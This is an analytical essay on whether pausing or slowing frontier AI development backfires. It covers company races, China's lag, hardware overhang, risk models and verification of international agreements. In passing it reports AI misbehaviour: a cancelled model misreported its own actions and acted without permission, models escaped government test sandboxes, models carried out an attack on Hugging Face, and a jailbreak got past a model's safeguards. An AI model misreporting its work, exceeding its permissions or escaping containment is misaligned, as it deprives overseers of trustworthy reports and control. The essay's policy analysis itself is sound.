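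The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the company would not release it. The model was better than all its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

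OpenAI said it would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and Astra High for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new top model, depending on when in October the cancelled one would have come out. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. In Gan's model, if a company arrived seven weeks after two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 31%. Even that probably overstates how much ground OpenAI lost, because it held back a release and went on developing more capable models.

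The case shows that a leading company can reject an unsafe model and have a stronger one ready within two months. It is much weaker evidence about a company that stops research for a year, which is the kind of restraint that could actually lose it the lead. OpenAI's decision also made sense whether or not anyone else trusted the company or followed its example, because people were going to use GPT-6.1 Astra for real work, and an assistant that misreports its own actions is both a bad product and a dangerous one.

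### What rivals learn from the leader

A company that holds back may also slow the companies behind it. Competitors can study a model once it is on sale and hire the people who built it. Karpf mentions competitors offering top Anthropic engineers eight or nine figures. If the companies behind need to learn from the leader in these ways, they will find it easier to catch up with a paused leader than to go much further on their own.

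Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its discoveries about capabilities immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps win the prize, and the companies slow to the pace of the common rule by themselves. Real companies keep much of their work secret and publish the rest late, which gives them a reason to race. Gan doesn't mention that published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals. The argument therefore depends partly on how much today's competitors rely on the leader, because the less they rely on it, the sooner they could overtake it if it stopped.

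### An argument every company can use

Any company that thinks it is more careful than a rival can use the argument against holding back, whether or not it is careful. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the usual case for racing as the claim that if "we" don't build it, "they" will. Every company is "they" to its rivals, so each can make the same claim. If they all act on it, no careful company drops out, but they all race, and that outcome carries a 75% risk in Gan's model.

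Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once there are enough competitors, companies will keep racing towards AGI even though they expect the race to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave all of them worse off than they would be under a rule that bound everyone.

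In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) also questions the value of winning. Writing mainly about rivalry between countries, Dung argues that whoever builds AGI first may not gain a decisive advantage over the rest. If the same is true of companies, falling behind for a while would be less serious than the argument suggests, and a careful company that lost the lead could still influence what happened next.

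None of this helps a company that stops alone for years while reckless competitors pass it. But until they pass it, they are only repeating what it has already done. A company with a three-month lead can spend about three months on safety before a competitor takes the lead. It can use those months only once, though, and pausing this year may leave it with no lead next year, when its systems could be more dangerous.

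## Would a slowdown in democracies let an authoritarian state take the lead?

A law that slowed every American AI company would keep a careful one from losing its place to a careless American rival, but it would not bind anyone in China, the only other country with companies near the frontier. Critics raised this objection within days of Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who sees AI as a contest the United States has to win.

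A slowdown would lead to existential catastrophe in this way only if it let China overtake the United States, China's lead gave it power over the rest of the world, and that power became a permanent tyranny. There is fairly good evidence on whether China would catch up, but the other two steps rest mostly on argument.

### How far behind China is

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a somewhat smaller gap. Open-weight models are trained models that anyone can download, and the best of them are Chinese. On 3 December 2026, the leading one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It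 grows by a day each day until a new open-weight model takes the lead, so it depends partly on when companies release their models.

China is further behind in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. In July the American and British governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap may be about to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, because of export controls and a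 crackdown on copying American models.

The score comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies may have had their models for some time before releasing them, which would make the true gap larger. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, which would make it smaller.

### What would happen to the gap during a slowdown

These figures show how long ago American companies were where Chinese ones are now. A government considering a slowdown needs to know how long China would take to catch up without what it gets from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it takes from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation, which means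 training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Such copying can bring a company close to the leader but not past it, and it yields less and less once the leader stops improving.

For this reason the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. China would cover four to eight months of American progress in that year, so its average speed would be a third to two-thirds of the American speed. The estimate is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much of China's progress is its own.

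The AI Futures Project concludes that the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most, and could speed up again if China were about to take over. In its example, a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Strict regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China would cut that risk to about 40%. Agreements with other countries could gain years or even decades, but China would have to sign them.

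Speeding up again in time requires knowing how advanced China's AI is. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones to themselves. If that continues, public benchmark scores will become a worse guide to China's progress, and the American government would have to rely on its intelligence agencies to know when to speed up.

Amodei sets a similar limit, holding that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*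 (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

A lead of four to eight months is too short to allow a delay of one or two years. Amodei's plan therefore depends on extending it, which helps explain why he wants both a slowdown and tighter export controls. Anthropic's paper claims that if the United States and its allies stopped chip smuggling, blocked Chinese access to foreign data centres and prevented distillation, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be roughly enough for the delay. Without the longer lead, most of the delay Amodei wants would require an agreement with China.

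### Why slowing down could lengthen the lead

Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and builds an AI that can do the work of its best researchers. If Chinese spies copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, the company loses its lead almost at once. If it had first spent some months securing its data centres, China might have closed half the gap, but the remaining three-month lead would have been harder to steal.

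The AI Futures Project thinks this could well happen, because American companies are far from able to keep out a powerful state's spies. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal most of it overnight. A slowdown gives companies time to improve their security, but doesn't ensure that they will. Securing the weights would not prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers.

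Parrack also argues that the more important American advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the ratio at a little over six, with 77% of capacity in the United States and 12% in China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company that had lost its lead by taking time to work on safety could then regain it.

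National totals may overstate this advantage. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single company to match the Americans. It judged that China had enough to match a leading American training cluster of about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But by 2030, training one leading model could take millions of chips, which would be much harder for China to find.

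Selling advanced chips to China could shrink the American lead far more than ordinary safety rules would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that rules on testing, disclosure and auditing add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold. It also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the United States allowed advanced chip sales to China. These figures are a good answer to people who oppose modest safety rules because of China but support chip exports, though they do not show that the United States could halt development for long and keep its lead.

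### Would the lead bring power over other countries?

Bauschard quotes Amodei, who thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks of misalignment that American companies are working to prevent. Even if China avoided misalignment, he believes it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

In its paper, Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. Anthropic adds that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks, and that better AI speeds up research on chips, materials and biotechnology, so a lead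 in AI would bring a lead in other fields too.

A lead of a few months matters more if takeoff is short. In the AI Futures Project's example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so a lead of four to eight months would be between a fifth and a half of it. One country could then have AI that outclassed every human scientist while the other's AI was still some way from that, a much bigger difference than the one between Claude and Kimi today. But haste is also most dangerous in a short takeoff, so anyone who uses this to argue that America must stay ahead has to accept that racing could be disastrous.

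Critics doubt that a lead in models would turn so easily into domination. Bauschard, who agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, asks what the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units, which a better model does not supply by itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. China seems to have a different theory. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as adopting AI rapidly throughout the economy, making cheap models that are good enough, and exporting to developing countries.

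A Chinese lead in AI models could still do harm, even if factories matter too. Astral Codex Ten points out that China already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing. If power comes from combining good models with the ability to build things, China would gain more from taking the lead in models than the United States gains from keeping it. For the same reason, the United States could stay six months ahead in models and still lose ground.

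Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. This seems unfair, because Amodei treats the two as separate possibilities and thinks both are bad. Bauschard's point is stronger against anyone who wants America to race, because it makes little difference which country wins if the winner cannot control its AI.

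A very long American lead would have its own dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Export controls that stretched the lead to two years could give safety researchers more time, but they could also give China a reason to strike early.

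### How a tyranny could become permanent

Every dictator has needed soldiers to enforce his rule, officials to carry out his orders, and workers to produce what the state lives on. All these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow seized power and sent tanks into the city, but the units they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The fear of such refusals makes rulers a little more careful.

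Advanced AI could remove this dependence. Anthropic's paper notes that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, and that powerful AI may make them unnecessary. A ruler could send armed drones against a crowd without the risk that soldiers would refuse to fire on their own relatives. Software that read every message could find the organisers of a protest before they met, a job that once took a huge staff of informers who could lie, leak or change sides. If machines also did most of the work, the ruler would lose little from a general strike or from leaving the population poor and uneducated.

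Such a regime would still have to survive the death of its leader. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not want to continue in the same way. He worried that new technology could make succession less of a problem, and that a world government would remove the free countries whose example had helped to undermine such regimes. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

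Later work suggests that AI could solve the problem of succession more thoroughly than Caplan imagined. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI systems could store a set of goals without error, check one another for changes, and enforce those goals for millions of years unless an outside force stopped them. A dictator's instructions could then remain in force long after the dictator died, with no successor able to relax them.

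Developers who intend to keep one party in power for ever need a perfectly obedient AI system, and a misaligned one might disobey them. Solving the technical problem of alignment would therefore not remove the danger of permanent one-party rule, and might increase it by giving rulers AI they could trust.

A permanent tyranny in one country would be terrible for its people, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if it spread to most of the world or ruined humanity's prospects in some other way. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues, against Amodei, that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. This is a fair objection to treating every Chinese success as a step towards world dictatorship, but it is less reassuring about a government with overwhelming military power that expected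 no effective resistance.

China could automate repression at home without leading the world in AI. Models a year behind the best American ones might be good enough to read messages and recognise faces, and Anthropic says the Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance. An American slowdown would mainly affect whether such a system could spread to other countries by force. Tyranny would still be possible if America led, because an American president or company with perfectly obedient AI could also hold power without human soldiers and officials.

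Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown had a 50% chance of giving China the lead, that lead had a 20% chance of becoming world domination, and that domination had a 50% chance of becoming permanent. The slowdown would then add five percentage points of existential risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, slowing down removes 35 points, so it would still be well worth doing. But if the risk from AI were only 6% to begin with and the slowdown halved it, the slowdown would remove only three points and do more harm than good. People who think misalignment is unlikely therefore have more reason to worry about China.

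### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Some evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies are less careful about safety than American ones. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese AI companies published any safety test results, and that none published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, refused dangerous requests about such weapons far less often than leading American models did. The American government's testing centre found that a model by DeepSeek, another Chinese company, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

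Anthropic competes with these companies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point about Amodei's essay in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But the tests came from the government and outside researchers.

Most of this evidence concerns misuse, meaning deliberate harm that people do with AI. It is much less informative about whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their systems, which is the danger Amodei expects from them. American developers do not clearly have a better record on this. Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment, but The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei and helped change his mind about slowing down.

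Chinese regulators are in some ways stricter than American ones. Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But the rules deal mainly with content, including political content the government forbids. A company could satisfy them without knowing how to control a system more capable than its engineers.

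China's public reaction to Amodei's plan was hostile. Its commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted cooperation with China would eventually be necessary while trying to deny it chips and widen the American lead. A government could reject that combination and still accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally. In September, Amodei welcomed at least one small step in that direction, White House measures to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

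Astral Codex Ten reports that China is also debating whether it can put safety first without losing to America. Chinese officials who favour caution have to answer colleagues who say the Americans will never slow down. An American slowdown would make caution easier to argue for.

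## Does a pause store up computing power and make later progress more abrupt?

A pause that bound both the United States and China would stop either from overtaking the other, but it could still end badly. Factories would keep making chips and builders would keep finishing data centres while nobody trained better models. When the pause ended, developers would have much more computing power than when it began, and they might rush through the most dangerous stages of AI development in a few months. Bostrom lists this stored-up power, known as hardware overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire.

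The idea is older than the debate over pauses. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone knew how to program it. Once somebody wrote the program, the existing machines could run many copies at once. Bostrom called this a "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In February 2023 Sam Altman argued that if AGI came sooner, there would be less of an overhang and takeoff would probably be slower. The next month, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and opponents cited the overhang as a reason to refuse.

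### How much faster progress could be

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan assumes that an AI company's computing power doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. A company that pauses for 12 months while its chips accumulate therefore restarts at twice its old speed.

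Without a pause, takeoff in this scenario lasts 18 months. If the company pauses for a year at the start, takeoff lasts only about 11 months once work resumes, so it ends five months late rather than twelve. The company at first moves twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause, but by the last stage it is only about 35% faster, because it would also have been adding chips if it had never paused.

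A longer pause has a much larger effect. Over five years, computing power would grow about a thousandfold, and research would restart at 32 times its old speed. By Gan's formula, the takeoff would then last about a month. That figure is not a realistic forecast, because chip production is unlikely to keep doubling every six months for five years. But it helps explain why the AI Futures Project worries more about overhangs from an international agreement, which could last for decades, than from a national slowdown, which could last a year or so. It calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved.

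### What accumulates besides chips

Improvements in algorithms can accumulate as well. A better algorithm lets a developer train an equally capable model with fewer chips, and researchers can often look for one by running small experiments. If a pause stopped only the largest training runs, these experiments would continue, and developers would come out of the pause with more chips and better algorithms.

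Gains from better chips and better algorithms multiply. Suppose each made training four times more efficient every year. After three years, each would have improved efficiency 64-fold, so the same budget would buy about 4,000 times as much effective computing power. If companies also doubled their budgets each year, they could buy about 33,000 times as much. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the pause slows only the training runs.

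Stored algorithms may be the harder problem, since a country that breaks an agreement can use them immediately. The AI Futures Project has proposed a long international agreement, called Plan A, under which companies would publish new algorithms and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought points out that a country could quickly gain a large advantage by using all the banned methods. Forethought also expects more and more companies and countries to acquire enough chips and know-how for a dangerously fast takeoff. When the agreement ends, the race could therefore be faster and have more competitors.

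The simplest pause the AI Futures Project suggests would require AI companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Before such a pause, companies could also generate and stockpile large amounts of training data. Their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models with less computing power, which would free chips for research when the pause ended.

What accumulates therefore depends on what the pause stops. A limit on large training runs still lets chips, algorithms and data accumulate. A halt to all research on more capable AI, if anyone could enforce it, would leave mostly chips to accumulate. Preventing a hardware overhang altogether would also require limiting the number of chips.

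### A pause that teaches nobody anything

Gan found that faster progress after a pause can be safer. To isolate the effect of growing computing power, Gan considered a pause during which safety researchers learn nothing useful, so any change in risk must come from how the pause alters the pace of development.

The model describes a company that uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. AI speeds up the research, so by the end of takeoff the same chips produce results ten times as fast as at the start. Together with the growing supply of chips, this makes research 28 times faster over 18 months. The company covers the upper half of the capability scale in the last three months, when about three-quarters of the danger occurs.

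At full speed, half of the danger is state risk, which here builds up every month that a model of a given capability exists. The other half is step risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger model.

To add up these dangers, Gan uses cumulative hazard. The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per month, provided one has not already happened. A rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The chance of a catastrophe during that year is slightly lower, about 11%, because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. In general, a cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of

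*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

The scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff changes it as follows:

| Effect of the pause | Change in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|
| Waiting a year with the first model | +0.0282 |
| Spending less time with each later model | −0.201 |
| Making the same advances in capability | 0 |
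| Total | −0.173 |

The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything. It falls because the company spends an extra year with the weak first model and then less time with the strong ones. The first model is fairly safe, with a state risk of only about 0.002 a month, compared with about 0.6 for the last one.

A late pause has the opposite effect because the company spends the extra year with a model that is already dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause in which the company learns nothing raises the overall risk if it begins after month 12.8. If it begins in month 15, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

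The overhang makes the early pause worthwhile here. If the number of chips stayed fixed, the company would restart at its old speed and save no time later. The pause would then add 0.0282 of hazard without avoiding any later, raising the chance of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points.

The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chose the growth of computing power, the square-root rule and the equal split between the two kinds of danger. None of these inputs is a measurement. If takeoff at full speed lasted 36 months, the pause would lower the risk by 2.3 points instead of 4.7. Others think the starting risk is much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. With a starting risk of 10% and everything else scaled in proportion, the pause would lower the risk by only a little over one point.

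### Whether speed itself is dangerous

The result depends most on the assumption that step risk is proportional to speed. If a company crosses the same range of capabilities twice as fast, step risk is twice as high each month but lasts half as many months. Hurrying therefore leaves total step risk unchanged and reduces state risk somewhat.

This seems to understate the risk of hurrying. Gan accepts that faster progress after a pause could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, citing work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Suppose the monthly danger from advancing rose with the square of speed. Doubling the speed would quadruple the monthly danger but halve its duration, so the total would double. Gan does not calculate this case, but with the other inputs unchanged, a year's pause at the start would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%.

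The assumption may be reasonable for small changes in speed, but it is hard to believe for very large ones, such as the change caused by the five-year pause. In Gan's model, that pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 59%, even though takeoff would last only a month and safety researchers would still have learned nothing. Few people would feel safer if the world went from automated AI research to superhuman AI in four weeks.

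People do not work faster when a company buys more chips. If models as flawed as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, arrived every week, a company might train the next one before anyone understood what was wrong with the last. Governments take even longer than companies to notice a danger and agree on what to do. But AI systems could do some of the testing, and extra chips would speed that up.

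How much an overhang matters also depends on what would have happened without a pause. Forethought argues that if takeoff was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could not make matters much worse. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented a rapid takeoff, chips accumulated during a pause could cause one. Gan's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that takeoff happens either way. People who are fairly optimistic about AI therefore have more reason to fear an overhang than pessimists do.

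### Few clear precedents

Good historical examples of a pause in technology leading to a sudden leap are hard to find, which suggests that pauses don't often have this effect. The land speed record comes closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers kept improving engines during and after the war and developed jet engines for aircraft, but jet engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to its pre-war trend.

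This is how an overhang is supposed to work, since an important component kept improving while the main activity stood still. But few people spent much money on breaking land speed records, and the delay might have been shorter if the records had mattered more. Racing cars were also a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so a halt in racing didn't slow engine development. AI companies, by contrast, are among the biggest customers for advanced chips, so a pause in AI could slow chip development.

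Naval treaties between the world wars are a more doubtful example of an overhang. They limited battleship construction while designers kept improving aircraft. The United States then built an enormous wartime fleet in which aircraft carriers were especially important. But the war explains much of this sudden growth, because the country would have built many ships to fight Japan with or without a treaty.

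Other cases show no leap. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began in 1920, so there is no sign that stored-up improvements had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. In 1974 biologists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a conference the following year, but under strict guidelines, some of which still apply. Optical cables and particle accelerators did progress slowly and then rapidly, but the slow periods came from the limits of existing designs, so they are poor evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

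These examples suggest that a sudden leap is unusual, but they cannot rule one out for AI. Governments have rarely paused a technology that was improving so quickly and that so many powerful companies and countries wanted, then let it resume without new restrictions.

### Whether chips would keep accumulating

A pause could slow the growth of computing power by reducing demand for it. Chip makers plan new factories years ahead, based on how many chips they expect to sell. If the largest AI companies stopped training bigger models, some of those factories would look like bad investments. Investors might also put less money into AI, and students might choose other careers if they expected a long pause. Less computing power and research would then accumulate than if factories and research budgets had kept growing at the old rate.

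During a pause, existing AI would still create a large demand for chips. Companies already use AI models to answer customers' questions and write software, and they could keep finding new uses for them. Chip makers also have customers outside AI. A short pause in training would probably have little effect on factories already under construction, and some companies might keep buying chips to be ready when training resumes.

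Computing power was already in use in 2026. Gan describes customers, safety research and capability research as competing for the same chips, so a company that gives more to one has less for the others. In a pause, customers would probably get most of the chips that researchers had been using. The overhang would then be mostly chips that were serving customers but that a company could switch back to research. Switching them back would reduce revenue and annoy customers, which might make the restart a little less abrupt, but a company that feared losing a race would probably do it anyway.

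Even a large overhang does not cancel the delay. If superintelligence would arrive in one year without a pause, and all developers stop for three, it arrives at least two years later, however fast the work goes afterwards. But people may lose time with the models that come just before superintelligence, which could be the most useful for learning how to control it. They lose none of that time if catching up takes as long as an ordinary takeoff would have. In Gan's example of a 12-month pause, they lose nearly seven months.

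Companies also need not use the extra chips for faster research. After a year's pause in Gan's model, a company would have four times as much computing power, so it could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could use the rest for customers or safety research. A rule that capped the share of chips used to make AI more capable could therefore prevent a sudden advance without anyone destroying chips. But somebody has to enforce the cap when the pause ends, and there may be nobody to do that if it ends because an agreement has collapsed.

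### Limiting chips or destroying them

The AI Futures Project designed Plan A partly with such a collapse in mind. In *AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues recommend the plan in the form of a story. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Because the two countries would have many more chips by the late 2030s than at the start, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the agreement broke down, the chips added since it began would be destroyed, for example by kill switches under the rival's control.

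The name recalls mutually assured destruction, the threat that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. Either country could destroy the other's new chips, but would have to expect to lose its own in return. A government would therefore gain much less by breaking the agreement and racing ahead. If one did so anyway, both sides would have roughly the chips they had when the agreement began, and the race would be slower than if they had kept all the new ones.

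That would deal with the hardware, but nobody can destroy a published algorithm. Plan A also requires companies to publish their AI research, which makes cheating easier to notice but ensures that every country knows the latest methods. So a race after the agreement could still be faster than one in 2029, even with the same number of chips.

The threat works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips by checking customer records and locating the huge data centres that contain most of them. Under Gan's square-root rule, the remaining 1.5% would support research at about 12% of the speed possible with all the chips. That is an upper limit, because a secret project would have to gather the missing chips in one place and power them without attracting attention.

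The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor and threaten each other's computing power but contains no procedures for making decisions. This matters for kill switches because somebody would have to decide whether a suspicious data centre was evidence of cheating or a paperwork mistake, and a wrong decision could destroy both countries' chips.

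Governments could instead limit how many chips anyone adds during the pause. Plan A does some of this by auctioning permits for scarce computing power and robots, with the proceeds going to the public, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. Limiting production would leave fewer chips to destroy later. There are also few factories to inspect, and Astral Codex Ten reports that all of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of the two. But customers would go without the extra chips even if the agreement never collapsed. A country that limited production on its own would also give up computing power it might need to stay ahead of a rival.

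The case for these limits depends partly on how danger changes with the speed of progress. If Gan's assumption is right, extra chips make a pause safer by shortening the time people spend with dangerous models, and a limit on chips would remove that benefit. If danger rises much faster than speed, the limit could prevent a disaster. Nobody has measured which is true, so a rule that can slow research when the pause ends seems safer than trusting that a rapid restart will do no harm.

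### Why growing computing power strains an agreement

Even if an overhang did no harm after a pause, it could make the pause harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months, but either could secretly restart. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. A year later, with more chips, it could do the same work in less than nine months.

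| Months into the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up secretly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

After two years, neither country has cheated, and the gap between their best models hasn't changed. But the leader now has less than half as much time to discover a secret project and respond before the follower catches up.

Inspectors therefore have to find cheating faster as the pause continues. Let *C* be what a country gains if both comply, *T* what it gains by cheating successfully, and *R* what it gets if both race, including when it cheats and the other side finds out in time. Let *m* be the monthly rate at which inspectors discover a secret project, and *w* the number of months available to discover it. A cheat escapes discovery with probability e^(−*mw*), so complying is at least as good as cheating when

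*C* ≥ *R* + (*T* − *R*)e^(−*mw*).

In Gan's example, where *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2 and *R* is 1.0, a 32% chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses more than it would have gained by getting away with it. But keeping the chance at 32% costs more when there is less time, and each country will pay for inspections only if they cost less than it gains from the agreement.

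With Gan's figure for the cost of inspections, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. That happens 18.9 months into the pause. Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
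| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own work | 10.9 |

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with similar computing power. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. Under the original assumptions, neither country would then find the agreement worthwhile.

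These dates are a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. Gan had no evidence of how much governments value survival or control over AI, and chose numbers for the example. The model also treats a temporary lead in capability as decisive, although in its own scenario the original leader would still be the first to complete takeoff. When Gan used the scenario's much higher risks of catastrophe, cooperation was worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its programme, so threatening to restart would not deter the follower.

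The prediction that the time to respond will shrink is more credible than any of the dates, because it assumes only that a secret project can use the extra chips. Having less time to respond is a serious problem for Plan A, which by Gan's account would stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Cheaper inspections and a reliable way to shut down a cheat's data centres immediately would help. A freeze on new chips would stop the follower from speeding up by adding hardware, although better algorithms could still shorten the time it needed.

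## Can a pause come too early to make AI safer?

Apart from any effect of stored-up chips, a pause makes AI safer only if people learn something useful during it. When the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt, opponents doubted that anyone would learn anything useful. Amodei still thinks slowing down "made little sense" then, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

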